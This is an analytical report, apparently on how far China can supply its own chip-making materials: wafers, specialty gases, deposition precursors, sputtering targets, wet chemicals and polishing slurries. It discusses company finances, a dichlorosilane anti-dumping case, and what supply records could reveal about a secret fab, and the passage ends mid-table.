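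Test wafers are still a large part of Chinese wafer makers' business. Eswin, a Xi'an company that makes only 300 mm wafers, earned about 60 percent of its 2025 revenue from prime wafers. NSIG wants to raise prime wafers to 80–85 percent of its sales volume within one to two years, so its present share is presumably lower. A Chinese maker's shipments could therefore far exceed its customers' declared wafer starts even if those customers declared all their production.

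### More wafers at lower prices

Eswin made and sold more than 1 million wafers in June 2026, according to 每日经济新闻's *西安奕材：12英寸电子级硅片单月产销突破100万片* (2026), a Chinese news report on a company announcement. It sold about 673,000 a month in 2025. Eswin expects to start production at a third plant, in Wuhan, in the first half of 2027. The three plants would have a combined capacity of more than 1.8 million wafers a month when fully running.

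NSIG's capacity for 300 mm wafers rose from 650,000 a month in 2024 to 850,000 in 2025. It reached 1 million by mid-2026, and the company expects 1.2 million by year-end, as 黄 (2026) reported in *硅片龙头，上半年净亏损9.65亿元！年内股价上涨逾两成*.

Eswin lost 289 million yuan on revenue of 1.59 billion in the first half of 2026, according to 中金在线's *西安奕材发布2026半年报* (2026). Its loss was about 15 percent smaller than a year earlier, and its revenue from epitaxial wafers grew by 53 percent. NSIG lost 965 million yuan, more than two and a half times its loss a year earlier, on revenue of 2.32 billion.

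NSIG's reply shows how prices contributed. Setting the average price of its 300 mm wafers in 2024 at 100, each wafer cost about 110 to make. In 2025 the cost fell to 105, but the price fell to 91, so NSIG lost more on each wafer despite making it more cheaply. In the first half of 2026, it sold over 90 percent more 300 mm wafers than a year earlier but earned only 57 percent more from them:

1.57 ÷ 1.90 ≈ 0.83

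Revenue per wafer therefore fell by at least 17 percent, though some of that may come from a larger share of cheap types.

NSIG blames a slow recovery in wafer demand and fierce competition among Chinese makers. It also says it may use pricing to win larger orders for ordinary wafers, so it is partly responsible for that competition. Prices account for only part of its losses. The 2025 loss of 1.51 billion yuan included a 411 million yuan write-down of businesses that make smaller wafers, and exchange rates added about 200 million yuan to its costs in the first half of 2026.

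Depreciation on new plants is another large cost, but it uses no cash in the year it is recorded. Eswin and NSIG both had positive operating cash flow in the first half of 2026, despite their losses. They can probably keep selling below full cost for years if someone else pays for expansion. In NSIG's case, a state-owned Shanghai investment group put 4 billion yuan into its main 300 mm subsidiary. This appears to be part of the 11.45 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) injection described in DIGITIMES's *China wafer champion turns to US$1.6B overhaul to stop losses* (2026).

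The price war may be easing. 中财网's *西安奕材-U产能加速释放 叠加硅片涨价驱动盈利拐点* (2026) reports a brokerage's view that spot prices for 300 mm wafers have risen since the second quarter of 2026. NSIG, however, describes prices as broadly stable this year but still lower than last year. The brokerage expects Eswin to lose 473 million yuan in 2026 and to be profitable by 2028.

Less information is available about the other makers. TCL Zhonghuan, whose affiliate Zhonghuan Advanced makes chip wafers, lost 9.26 billion yuan in 2025. But EnergyTrend, a solar industry news site, reports that solar products brought in 22.7 billion of the company's 29.05 billion yuan in revenue, so the loss is weak evidence about its chip wafer business. Hangzhou Lion Microelectronics makes wafers in several sizes, and Hangzhou Semiconductor Wafer (中欣晶圆) is an affiliate of the Japanese company Ferrotec. NSIG compares their finances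 with its own. A company writes down its inventory when it expects to sell it for less than it cost, so a high figure in the third column can be a sign of pressure on prices.

| Company | 300 mm capacity, mid-2026 (wafers a month) | Share of stock value written down, end of 2025 | Debt as share of assets, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eswin | About 1 million | 11% | 31% |
| NSIG | 1 million | 15% | 26% |
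| Lion | – | 13% | 47% |
| Hangzhou Semiconductor Wafer | – | 34% | 45% |
| TCL Zhonghuan (mostly solar) | – | 18% | 49% |

### The 70 percent target

Nikkei Asia's *China targets 70% advanced domestic silicon wafer use by 2026* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the government wants more than 70 percent of the wafers used by Chinese chipmakers to be made in China in 2026. The sources describe the goal as an "unspoken mandate" to buy domestic 12-inch (300 mm) wafers. China is already largely self-reliant in the smaller 8-inch size.

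Nikkei Asia cites no published policy for the target but describes pressure on buyers. SMIC has asked its chip-design customers to accept domestic wafers, and the display maker BOE has asked its display driver chip suppliers to do the same. Eswin says its wafers have become the default for new domestic fabs.

The report does not make clear whether the target covers foreign-owned fabs in China, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix. "Its chipmakers" suggests Chinese companies, but an executive quoted in the article speaks of 30 percent of "the market" remaining open to foreign suppliers. The difference is large. SEMI forecasts, cited by NSIG, put 300 mm fab capacity in mainland China at 3.21 million wafers a month in 2026, including about 2.5 million at Chinese-owned fabs. If every fab ran fully, the target would require:

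0.70 × 2.5 million = 1.75 million wafers a month for Chinese-owned fabs

0.70 × 3.21 million ≈ 2.25 million wafers a month for all fabs

Eswin claims that a capacity of 1.2 million wafers a month would meet 40 percent of domestic demand, which implies demand of 3 million a month. That is closer to the figure for all fabs, though Eswin may have counted only demand from Chinese-owned fabs and added test wafers.

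Bernstein Research analyst David Dai estimated that China met about 50 percent of its demand for 300 mm wafers by 2025. Neither the government nor the two largest makers seem to have published a later figure, but the makers' expansion makes the target plausible. Eswin and NSIG each expect to have capacity for 1.2 million wafers a month by the end of 2026. Their combined nominal capacity would be enough to meet either version of the target.

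Prime wafers, the ones that become chips, are harder for China to supply. If they made up 60 percent of Eswin's June sales and 80 percent of NSIG's capacity, the two companies could supply about 1.4 million a month, or 56 percent of capacity at Chinese-owned fabs and 44 percent of capacity at all fabs in China. The estimate is rough, because Eswin's 60 percent is a share of revenue and NSIG's 80 percent is a goal. Other Chinese makers would add to the total, while exports would reduce it. China could plausibly supply 70 percent of all the wafers it uses this year and still import a large share of its prime wafers.

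### How many reach advanced chips

Eswin's prices suggest that much of its output is not top grade. In 2025 it sold 8.07 million wafers, with a combined area of about 885 million square inches, for $387 million, or about $0.44 per square inch. That is about half the world average that year of $0.89, based on sales of about $11.4 billion for 12.9 billion square inches, excluding silicon-on-insulator wafers, a costly special type. Eswin's many test wafers and the Chinese price war probably each explain part of the gap, so one cannot tell from the average price how many prime wafers went to advanced fabs.

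Chinese wafer makers appear to be stronger in memory than in logic. Eswin says it ranks first or second among all suppliers, including foreign ones, of 300 mm wafers to China's leading memory makers. At China's leading contract chipmakers, it claims that rank only among mainland suppliers, which suggests that foreign makers still sell more there. At NSIG, polished wafers brought in about 63 percent of 300 mm revenue in 2025 and epitaxial wafers about 37 percent. Some of the epitaxial wafers go into power devices, so logic chips account for less than 37 percent, and advanced logic for even less.

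NSIG says it is the only Chinese company supplying many of the country's main fabs with high-end wafers for advanced processes, but it does not name a node or give a quantity. It also says China is short of mid-range and high-end 300 mm wafers. The executive quoted by Nikkei Asia thinks Chinese wafers can already meet demand for older chips, but that some advanced production still needs foreign wafers.

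Park Jae-geun, a semiconductor professor at Hanyang University in Seoul, told The Korea Herald that TSMC is unlikely to use Chinese wafers for advanced mass production. TSMC buys wafers from NSIG and Eswin, but it also makes many older chips, so those purchases are weak evidence that the wafers are good enough for the most advanced nodes. Park's view applies less to SMIC, whose foreign supplies are less secure.

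The established leaders are Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO of Japan, GlobalWafers of Taiwan, Siltronic of Germany and SK Siltron of South Korea. Bernstein estimates that Chinese makers' share of world capacity rose from 3 percent in 2020 to about 28 percent in 2025. That share overstates their position, because it includes plants not yet running at full capacity and does not measure quality. The five incumbents probably remain well ahead in high-end logic wafers. Makers of advanced memory most likely already use Chinese wafers in large numbers, but SMIC's 7 nm lines probably use only a small part of Chinese wafer output.

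A secret fab that started 10,000 wafers a month would need only about 1 percent of what Eswin sold in June, plus test wafers. Its difficulty would be finding a domestic wafer good enough for 7 nm, but one may already exist if NSIG's claim is accurate.

If the fab still needed foreign wafers, how often it had to buy them would depend on how many it kept in stock. NSIG says customers now hold enough wafers for 45 to 60 days, compared with more than 90 days during the last boom. A fab that expected inspections could store far more, since properly sealed wafers last much longer than photoresist. If the fab bought domestic wafers instead, the foreign sales records closest to it in the supply chain might be those for the polysilicon and quartz crucibles its wafer maker imported.

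## Gases, deposition precursors and sputtering targets

Besides wafers, a fab needs dozens of gases and metals to make chips, and China's ability to supply its own differs sharply from one to the next. Chinese companies make so much nitrogen trifluoride, a cleaning gas, that they export it. But Japan supplied about 60 percent of China's dichlorosilane, a gas used to deposit thin films, in the first half of 2025.

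### Etching, cleaning, doping and laser light

Memory makers have to etch deep, narrow holes through silicon oxide without widening them. Hexafluorobutadiene suits this because its molecules contain a lot of carbon relative to fluorine. Inside the etching machine, an electric field breaks the molecules up. The fluorine etches the oxide, while carbon-rich fragments form a thin coating on every surface. Ions striking straight down keep clearing the coating from the bottom of the hole, so the hole gets deeper while the coating protects its sides.

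Nitrogen trifluoride cleans the machines rather than the wafers. A deposition tool also leaves film on its own walls, and flakes of it can fall on later wafers. The tool splits the gas apart, and the freed fluorine turns silicon deposits into another gas that pumps can remove:

4 NF₃ + 3 Si → 3 SiF₄ + 2 N₂

Removing a kilogram of silicon with nitrogen trifluoride takes at least 3.4 kilograms of the gas, which helps explain why the industry needs thousands of tonnes of it.

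Ion implanters use much smaller amounts of gas. They get boron, phosphorus and arsenic from gases such as boron trifluoride, phosphine and arsine. Phosphine and arsine can kill at very low concentrations, so a supplier needs safe packaging as well as a pure product.

DUV scanners need gas for their lasers. The gas in an ArF laser is more than 95 percent neon, with a little argon and a trace of fluorine. An electric discharge briefly joins argon and fluorine into a molecule that gives off 193 nm light as it falls apart. Krypton and fluorine give 248 nm light in the same way. The fluorine slowly reacts with the inside of the laser, so the fab has to keep replacing the mixture.

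Tungsten hexafluoride reacts with hydrogen to form solid tungsten, which fills the contact holes that connect transistors to the wiring above. In many 3D flash chips, tungsten also forms the control lines between the layers.

### Keeping a gas pure until it reaches the wafer

Gas makers usually purify their products by distillation, which separates substances that boil at different temperatures. Distillation works badly when an impurity boils at almost the same temperature as the product. Nitrogen trifluoride boils at about −129 °C and carbon tetrafluoride, a common contaminant, at about −128 °C. Makers need other methods to separate them, such as porous solids that trap one gas more readily than the other.

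The maker then has to prove that the gas is pure, which requires an instrument that can detect a few molecules of water or metal compound among billions of gas molecules. The gas may also corrode the instrument.

A cylinder can also contaminate the clean gas inside it. One milligram of water left on the wall of a cylinder adds 100 ppb of water to 10 kilograms of gas. Water also reacts with tungsten hexafluoride to form solid particles and hydrogen fluoride, which corrodes the metal. Suppliers therefore polish the inside of each cylinder, bake it under vacuum and treat the surface before filling it. Liao argues that a gas company needs to handle purification, testing, transport and on-site service, because a fab cannot tolerate an interruption.

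### Plenty of some gases

Peric, a subsidiary of the state shipbuilder CSSC, has the clearest published figures on scale of any Chinese gas maker. It makes more than 60 specialty gases, and its new plant in Hohhot can produce 7,500 tonnes of nitrogen trifluoride a year, according to China Daily's *Commissioning of Hohhot's new company injects momentum into semiconductor manufacturing* (2025). It also makes tungsten hexafluoride and hexafluorobutadiene.

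Peric earned 348 million yuan on revenue of 1.90 billion yuan in the first half of 2026 (Niu 2026, *STAR Market Releases Its First Half-Year Report*). Judging by the dividend figures in its 2025 annual report, it earned about as much in all of 2025.

China could make 47,000 tonnes of nitrogen trifluoride a year by November 2025, 32 percent more than a year earlier, according to Mysteel's *China nitrogen trifluoride capacity rises 32% YoY by Nov* (2025). Exports reached a five-year high of 552 tonnes that September, a rate that would use about 14 percent of capacity over a full year. SMM's *Sichuan Zhongfluorine Completes High-Purity SF6 Project* (2026) describes a plant that will add another 5,000 tonnes. *电子特气国产提升空间广阔，产能过剩风险显现*, a study by the Shenzhen consultancy 深企投产业研究院 (2025), warns of overcapacity but also describes plenty of room for further localization. These findings are compatible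 because the surplus is in the gases that many companies already make.

Foreign fabs may depend more on China for tungsten hexafluoride than Chinese fabs depend on imports. Makers produce the gas from tungsten powder and fluorine, and Beijing controls tungsten exports. TrendForce's *Peric Special Gases Drives China's Tungsten Gas Push Amid Memory Boom* (2026) reports that South Korean and Japanese suppliers raised their prices by 70 to 90 percent in early 2026, and describes China's curbs as the widely accepted cause. Inspectors would probably learn little about a secret Chinese fab from foreign sales of this gas.

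Haohua, another state-owned maker, can produce 10,000 tonnes of gases a year and claims up to 60 percent of the domestic market for some of them. SMM's *Haohua Technology* (2025) reports that it was still developing mixtures for lithography lasers in September 2025. Huate is further ahead with these mixtures and advertises approvals for several of them from ASML and from Gigaphoton, a Japanese maker of scanner lasers. These approvals are useful evidence, because a bad mixture can damage the laser and neither ASML nor Gigaphoton has a reason to favour a Chinese supplier. Huate is medium-sized, with revenue of 1.40 billion yuan in 2024, according to its audit report. Jinhong's best-known electronic gases are ultra-pure ammonia and nitrous oxide, which fabs use to deposit nitride and oxide films.

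Capacity in tonnes is a poor guide to whether China could supply every gas for a 7 nm line, because thousands of tonnes of nitrogen trifluoride cannot replace a few tonnes of hexafluorobutadiene. Liao considers Chinese makers further along in gases than in advanced photoresist, but still sees gaps in specialized gases and in gases for advanced nodes.

### Growing a film one layer at a time

In ordinary chemical vapour deposition, the fab feeds all the ingredients in together, and the film grows for as long as they flow. Dichlorosilane and ammonia, for example, form silicon nitride:

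3 SiH₂Cl₂ + 4 NH₃ → Si₃N₄ + 6 HCl + 6 H₂

This is fast, but the film tends to grow thicker near the top of a deep hole than at the bottom, because the gas reaches the top first. Atomic layer deposition avoids the problem by letting in one ingredient at a time. With the same two gases, a cycle has four steps:

1. The machine lets in dichlorosilane. Its molecules bond to the surface until they have filled every available site, and then the reaction stops.
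2. An inert gas sweeps out the leftover dichlorosilane.
3. The machine lets in ammonia, usually activated by a plasma. It replaces the remaining chlorine with nitrogen and leaves a fresh surface for the next cycle.
4. The inert gas sweeps the chamber again.

If each cycle adds about 0.1 nm, a 10 nm film takes about 100 cycles. Extra dichlorosilane in the first step does not make the film thicker, so the film can grow as thick at the bottom of a hole as at the top.

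Chinese fabs need to control film thickness partly because they lack EUV machines and rely on multipatterning instead. In one common form of multipatterning, the fab coats the sides of a printed line with a thin film, removes the line and uses the two remaining strips of film as a finer pattern, so the film's thickness sets the width of the feature.

Dichlorosilane is one of the simpler precursors. To deposit hafnium oxide, which insulates the gates of advanced transistors, a fab needs a compound that carries hafnium atoms as vapour. The compound must evaporate when gently heated but not break down on the way to the wafer, and many such compounds react with air or water. Hafnium also occurs in nature with zirconium, and the two are difficult to separate because their chemistry is almost identical.

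A new precursor has to suit the machine as well as the film. If it evaporates slightly faster than the old one, the fab may have to change the temperature of the container or the length of each pulse. Liao lists advanced precursors, along with photoresist, among the hardest materials for China to replace, and argues that their makers cannot develop them without help from toolmakers and fabs.

Nata is one of the main domestic precursor suppliers and the best-known Chinese maker of ArF resist. It started with metal-containing compounds for LED makers. The brokerage note by Zhao described precursors and specialty gases as the stable base of Nata's business, which suggests regular orders, though most of these could be for making older chips.

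### Dichlorosilane: the anti-dumping case

The best public evidence on any single Chinese deposition material comes from a trade dispute over dichlorosilane. On 8 December 2025 the Chinese company Tangshan Sunfar asked the commerce ministry to investigate imports of the gas from Japan, alleging that producers there were selling it too cheaply in China (dumping). The ministry opened the case on 7 January 2026, a day after China restricted exports of dual-use goods to Japan.

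The ministry issued its preliminary ruling on 7 September. Since 8 September, importers have had to pay customs a cash deposit of 99.2 percent of the price of gas from Shin-Etsu and most other Japanese producers, and 80.8 percent for gas from Denal Silane, a joint venture of Japan's Denka and France's Air Liquide. Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, protested and said Tokyo would "respond appropriately", according to Chan and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Japan cries foul as China slaps 99.2% import duty on key chemical*.

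The ministry appears not to have issued a final ruling by early October. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2026), an entry in a database of trade measures, lists the investigation as still in progress. It should normally finish by 7 January 2027 but can take six more months, according to The Straits Times' *China launches anti-dumping probe into dichlorosilane imports from Japan*. If the ministry reverses its finding, importers get their deposits back.

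The high rates depend heavily on Sunfar's own evidence. Shin-Etsu gave the ministry its export sales but no supporting documents, home-market prices or production costs, so the ministry used Sunfar's figures. Denal Silane supplied more, but the ministry rejected its export prices because a Chinese affiliate of Air Liquide had not documented its resales. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how cheaply Japanese producers were selling, and the ruling's market figures are more useful.

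| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese demand (tonnes) | 333 | 340 | 446 | 245 |
| Imports from Japan (tonnes) | 265 | 237 | 293 | 146 |
| Japan's share of the Chinese market | 80% | 70% | 66% | 60% |
| Output of all Chinese makers (tonnes) | 19 | 98 | 140 | 74 |
| Price of Japanese gas (yuan per kilogram) | 323 | 245 | 223 | 220 |

Chinese output grew more than sevenfold in two years. Dividing output by demand gives 31 percent for 2024, but the localization rate was probably lower, because some of Sunfar's output did not reach the Chinese market. The ministry published Sunfar's figures only as ranges and index numbers, but combining those for different years implies that Sunfar made 102 to 119 tonnes in 2024. It supplied 10 to 15 percent of the Chinese market, or at most 67 tonnes, so at least 35 tonnes went into storage, abroad or into other products.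 Excluding those 35 tonnes, Chinese makers met at most about 24 percent of demand, unless other Chinese makers were selling off old stock.

Most of Sunfar's plant stood idle. The same ranges imply that it used 15 to 25 percent of its capacity in 2024, which puts that capacity between

102 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 410 tonnes and 119 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 790 tonnes a year.

Even at the low end, the idle capacity is about 300 tonnes, slightly more than Japan sold to China that year. Sunfar could probably replace the Japanese gas by volume if fabs accepted its product.

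It is less certain whether they would. Shin-Etsu and Air Liquide told the ministry that their gas was more reliable and was used in advanced chips. The ministry rejected this because the companies had no proof, and because several customers already bought both Chinese and Japanese gas. Those purchases show that some fabs had accepted the Chinese gas for some uses, but not that it works at every step or node. The ruling's definition of dichlorosilane also requires only a purity above 99 percent, so a tonne could contain almost 10 kilograms of impurities, far too much for an advanced fab.

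Sunfar's gas was cheaper than the Japanese product throughout the period, yet most of the market stayed with Japan, which suggests a difference in quality or trust. Some fabs must have thought the Japanese gas was worth the higher price, or that switching was too much trouble. Sunfar lost money every year and complained that customers used falling Japanese prices to demand further cuts.

### Will the deposits make fabs switch?

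The Next Web's *China put a 99.2% duty on a chemical chip fabs need* (2026) calls the top rate close to prohibitive and argues that it stops the goods as effectively as an export licence would. That seems too strong. At 223 yuan a kilogram, all the Japanese dichlorosilane sold in China in 2024 was worth about 65 million yuan, so a 99.2 percent duty would cost Chinese buyers about another 65 million yuan in total.

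If YMTC bought a fifth of that gas, the deposits would cost it about 13 million yuan a year. One percentage point of yield was worth about 2.1 billion yuan a year at early 2026 prices, so switching to Chinese gas to avoid the deposits would lose money if it lowered yield by more than about 0.006 percentage points. YMTC could reasonably pay the deposits and keep the supplier it trusts.

Import volumes after September would show better than reports of trouble at Chinese fabs whether a domestic substitute was ready. The Next Web expects such reports, or their absence, to show this, but fabs without trouble could simply be paying the deposit on imports. Li (2026), in *China's up to 99.2% anti-dumping duty on Japan DCS*, thinks the measure may speed up the move to domestic gas. It could do so by giving fabs another reason to finish trials already under way, or by letting Sunfar charge enough to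 stop losing money.

Sunfar argued that the duties would not seriously disrupt chipmakers, according to Geopolitechs' *China Launches Anti-Dumping Investigation into Japanese Semiconductor Materials Used in Chip Manufacturing*. The ministry's willingness to act gives that claim only modest support, because the duties would cost little enough for Beijing to accept even if Chinese gas is not yet ready for advanced fabs.

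The case also shows that an inspector might learn little from a supplier's records. Dichlorosilane shares a customs code with other chemicals, so the ministry could not measure imports from customs data and relied on an industry body's estimate. Air Liquide ships its gas to an affiliate in China, which repackages and resells it, so the invoice in Japan might not name the fab. Both Shin-Etsu and Air Liquide said they did not know exactly what their customers made with the gas.

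At roughly the national average rate of use, a secret fab starting 10,000 wafers a month would need only one or two tonnes of the gas a year, less than 1 percent of Japan's sales to China. To find it, inspectors would need the Chinese affiliate's delivery records as well as the Japanese exporter's.

### Chinese owner, Korean plant

Air Liquide's affiliate is a foreign-owned business in China, while Yoke Technology, a company in Jiangsu province, owns a precursor maker abroad. In the late 2010s it took over UP Chemical, a South Korean company whose customers include the memory maker SK Hynix. The acquisition gave Yoke working recipes and a supplier that a demanding fab had already approved. Developing these in China would have taken many years.

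Precursors that Yoke's UP Chemical makes in Korea can count as Chinese or foreign. Suppose a fab in China uses 10 tonnes of precursor a year, of which 2 tonnes come from plants in China, 5 from UP Chemical's Korean plant and 3 from other foreign companies. The localization rate is 70 percent if UP Chemical's Korean output counts as Chinese supply, and 20 percent if only goods made in China count.

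For trade controls and verification, the location of the plant matters more than its owner. The 5 tonnes from Korea still cross a border, so the South Korean government can require a licence for them. Korean customs officers and the plant's own staff can also keep records that the Chinese government does not control. A Chinese parent company might discourage its Korean subsidiary from volunteering information, but it could not easily exempt the subsidiary from Korean law.

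That protection lasts only while production stays in Korea. If Yoke moved the recipe to a plant in China and the fab approved the new plant's product, the precursor would no longer appear in border records. The localization rate based on ownership would still be 70 percent, so an analyst watching only that figure would miss the change. Moving a recipe takes time because the new plant has to match the old one's impurities and pass the fab's tests again, but it should be much quicker than inventing the precursor.

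### Metal targets

Fabs deposit some metal layers by sputtering atoms from a solid target. Copper wiring, for example, usually needs a thin tantalum layer to stop the copper from spreading into the insulator around it. Sputtering can deposit both that layer and the first film of copper.

Target makers start with very pure metal. A copper target that is 99.9999 percent pure contains at most 1 gram of impurities per tonne. The metal consists of crystals called grains, and atoms leave some crystal faces more easily than others, so a target with large or uneven grains wears unevenly and leaves an uneven film. Makers therefore forge, roll and heat the metal to make the grains small and similar throughout.

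The maker then bonds the target to a metal plate that carries away heat. A gap in the bond creates a hot spot, which can crack the target or cause an electric arc that throws droplets of metal onto the wafer. A buyer may not discover the gap until the target has been in use for weeks.

Liao ranks some sputtering targets among the materials in which Chinese companies have advanced fastest. The main makers are Konfoong, also known as Jiangfeng, and Grikin, a subsidiary of the state-controlled metals company Grinm. Konfoong lists TSMC and SMIC among its customers. TSMC can buy from the established Japanese and American makers, so its orders are better evidence of quality than orders from a fab under sanctions. As with wafers, though, TSMC may be buying partly for its older lines.

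Targets would give inspectors fewer clues than gases because fabs need so little metal. A 50 nm copper film on a 300 mm wafer weighs about 0.03 grams. If a chip needs ten such films and half of the sputtered copper lands on the wafer, then:

0.03 × 10 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6 grams per wafer

A fab starting 10,000 wafers a month would sputter about 6 kilograms of copper each month, or 72 kilograms a year. It would have to buy more than that, since it replaces each target well before the metal runs out, but the total would still fit in a small storeroom. Because targets keep for years, a secret fab could buy several years' supply before starting production.

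## Wet chemicals, polishing slurries and pads

A fab that starts 10,000 wafers a month sputters only about 6 kilograms of copper in that time, but it goes through roughly 400 tonnes of acids and other liquids. The estimate rests on an industry association's forecast that fabs in China will need 1.58 million tonnes of wet chemicals in 2026, which Sinophorus's *2025年年度报告* (2026), the chemical maker's annual report, quotes. Spread over SEMI's forecast of China's 300 mm capacity, that comes to

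1,580,000 tonnes ÷ (3.21 million wafers × 12 months) ≈ 41 kg per wafer.

Fabs with smaller wafers use part of the total, so the true average is lower, though advanced wafers need more cleaning than most. Chinese companies already make a lot of this liquid, and they sell polishing slurries and pads on a far larger scale than any Chinese company sells ArF resist.

### How the acids clean and etch

Sulfuric acid and hydrogen peroxide react to form a stronger oxidizer, which turns leftover photoresist into carbon dioxide and water. The peroxide breaks down as it works and dilutes the acid, so the fab has to keep adding fresh chemicals and eventually discard the bath.

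Ammonia with peroxide removes particles. The peroxide grows a very thin oxide on the silicon and the ammonia dissolves it, which loosens anything sitting on top. The particles and the wafer both carry a negative charge in this alkaline liquid, so the wafer repels the particles and they don't settle again.

Hydrofluoric acid dissolves silicon oxide but hardly touches silicon:

SiO₂ + 6 HF → H₂SiF₆ + 2 H₂O

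A fab can use hydrofluoric acid to strip an oxide film and stop at the silicon underneath. It often adds ammonium fluoride to replace the fluoride that the reaction uses up, which keeps the etching rate steady. Phosphoric acid at about 160 °C removes silicon nitride and leaves most of the oxide.

### What a grade covers

Sinophorus, in Hubei province, sells sulfuric acid, phosphoric acid and hydrogen peroxide in bulk and claims the highest SEMI grade for all three. That grade is G5 for sulfuric acid and peroxide but G3 for phosphoric acid, which has its own SEMI scale. The company reports less than 2 ppt of sodium and other metals in its best peroxide and up to 5 ppb in its phosphoric acid, a limit 2,500 times as high. A buyer can therefore learn very little by comparing the grades of different chemicals.

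Even a G5 acid can pick up metal from its drum, so Sinophorus is also developing cleaner drums. The company says particle counts in its sulfuric acid now match those in sulfuric acid from Germany's BASF.

A top grade does not guarantee orders from advanced fabs. Sinophorus makes ammonia solution to G5, but it supplies only small amounts while most potential customers test it. It also says its main products suit processes at 28 nm and below, and it counts all of those as advanced, so a customer with nothing finer than a 28 nm line would count as an advanced fab.

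### Why the bulk acids came first

Acids are heavy and cheap, so importing them costs a lot relative to their price. Peroxide and ammonia solutions are often about 70 percent water, so the buyer pays to ship mostly water. Many of these chemicals are also dangerous. Peroxide slowly releases oxygen and can burst a sealed container, and hydrofluoric acid is toxic and corrosive.

Sinophorus's accounts for 2025 show the difference between bulk chemicals and formulated ones, which combine several ingredients for a particular job.

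| | Bulk chemicals | Formulated chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Sales (tonnes) | 171,342 | 12,310 |
| Revenue (million yuan) | 1,093 | 245 |
| Average price (yuan per tonne) | 6,380 | 19,900 |
| Transport cost (yuan per tonne) | 594 | 770 |
| Transport cost as share of revenue | 9.3% | 3.9% |
| Gross margin | 30% | 38% |

Most of those deliveries were within China. A Japanese or Korean supplier would also have to pay for sea freight and port handling. EUV resist, by contrast, would cost more than 3 million yuan a tonne at the price Digital Today gives, so its maker could ship it by air without adding much to the total cost.

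Sinophorus also has local ingredients. Its parent company, Xingfa, is a major producer of the yellow phosphorus used to make phosphoric acid. Sinophorus makes its own liquid sulfur trioxide for sulfuric acid, because few companies sell it and it is dangerous to transport over long distances. It also purifies used acid for reuse, a service that an overseas supplier would find hard to offer.

Sinophorus's customers include SMIC, YMTC, the memory maker CXMT, TSMC and SK Hynix. As with sputtering targets, TSMC's approval is good evidence of quality but doesn't show which lines use the product. SK Hynix's approval is slightly less independent, since one of its investment companies owns shares in Sinophorus. The Big Fund's second phase also owns shares in Sinophorus.

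Sinophorus sold 48 percent more bulk chemicals to chipmakers by weight in 2025, but its revenue from them rose only 38 percent. Its average price therefore fell by about 6 percent, which fits its chairman's complaint about low-price competition. The company has room to grow, since it sold about 184,000 tonnes of wet chemicals and its annual report lists capacity of 404,200 tonnes a year, including some raw materials. The chairman's capacity figure of 460,000 tonnes, which Cheng reported in March 2026, may include newer plants or count capacity differently. Company revenue rose another 37 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to its quarterly report.

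No single Chinese company dominates wet chemicals. Sinophorus's 2024 sales to chipmakers, including some exports, equalled about 9 percent of the Chinese chip industry's demand by weight. Liao also lists Jianghua, Crystal Clear and Grandit among the companies replacing imports. Jianghua makes a broad range of acids and etchants, Crystal Clear is best known for high-purity peroxide, and Grandit mainly sells developer, much of it to display makers.

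### Etchants and cleaners that took longer

A 3D flash chip starts as a stack of alternating oxide and nitride layers. The fab cuts slits through the stack and lets in hot phosphoric acid, which removes the nitride from between the oxide layers. Tungsten then fills the gaps. Suppose the acid has to eat 2,000 nm sideways from a slit, and each oxide layer is 25 nm thick. If the acid removes nitride 40 times as fast as oxide, the oxide nearest the slit could lose

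2,000 ÷ 40 = 50 nm

from each exposed face, so the layer would disappear. At a ratio of 2,000 to 1, it would lose only 1 nm.

Plain phosphoric acid usually etches silicon nitride tens of times faster than silicon oxide. Additives containing silicon slow the etching of the oxide, but too much dissolved silicon can settle out and clog the gaps. The acid also takes longer to reach the bottom of a taller stack, so a recipe that works for one generation of memory may fail in the next.

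Sinophorus spent seven years developing a selective etchant of this kind before the product passed tests on a production line and small deliveries began in 2025. Shanghai Sinyang's etchant for 3D flash memory took about as long. Sinophorus could make phosphoric acid, the main ingredient, to the highest grade years before it could sell the etchant. It estimates that more than half of the world's electronic-grade phosphoric acid goes into selective etchants.

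Post-etch cleaners present a similar problem. When a fab etches a hole down to a copper wire, the etching gas leaves residue on the walls. Sulfuric acid with peroxide would remove it but also attack the copper. A post-etch cleaner has to dissolve the residue without damaging the fragile insulator around the hole, and it needs an inhibitor to protect the copper. In one development programme for such cleaners, Sinophorus tested eight products on production lines, and customers adopted four.

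The company had developed 81 formulated chemicals by the end of 2025, 18 of which entered use that year. It also reports orders for etchants designed for 5 nm processes and advanced packaging, but these etchants had undergone only preliminary tests, so the orders are probably for trial quantities. The company acknowledges in its annual report that Chinese wet chemicals still clearly lag behind foreign ones at advanced nodes.

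### How polishing flattens a wafer

Polishing combines chemistry and rubbing. In a copper slurry, an oxidizer such as hydrogen peroxide turns the metal's surface into a weaker film, and abrasive particles tens of nanometres across scrape it off. An inhibitor coats the copper and slows corrosion. The pad rubs this coating off the high spots but barely touches the low ones, so the high spots wear away faster.

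The pad is a polyurethane disc with pores and grooves that spread the slurry and carry away debris. Its surface becomes smooth in use, so the machine keeps roughening it with a diamond-covered disc until the pad wears out.

Engineers estimate the speed of polishing with Preston's equation:

removal rate = K × P × V

P is the pressure on the wafer, V is its speed relative to the pad, and K is a coefficient that engineers measure for each combination of slurry, pad and film. With K = 5 × 10⁻¹³ per pascal, a pressure of 14,000 pascals and a speed of 1 metre per second:

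5 × 10⁻¹³ × 14,000 × 1 = 7 × 10⁻⁹ metres, or 7 nm, per second

At that rate, the fab needs 100 seconds to remove 700 nm of copper. A new slurry with a K 5 percent higher would remove 735 nm in the same time. The extra 35 nm could be a large part of the depth of a fine copper wire. The fab can shorten the polish to about 95 seconds or use a sensor to stop when the film clears, but neither helps if the new slurry removes copper faster at the edge of the wafer than in the middle.

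The equation also explains why polishing flattens the surface, since a ridge under three times the pressure of the hollow beside it wears three times as fast. But the equation leaves out the copper that dissolves without rubbing, so it cannot predict how well an inhibitor will protect the hollows.

### Why each film needs its own slurry

A slurry that works on one film can be useless or harmful on another. The table gives typical chemistry and the progress Dinglong reports on its own slurries in its *2025年年度报告* (2026).

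| Film | What the slurry has to do | Dinglong in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Copper and the barrier metal beneath it | Oxidize copper while limiting corrosion; a separate slurry then removes the barrier without hollowing out the copper | First orders; several products growing in volume |
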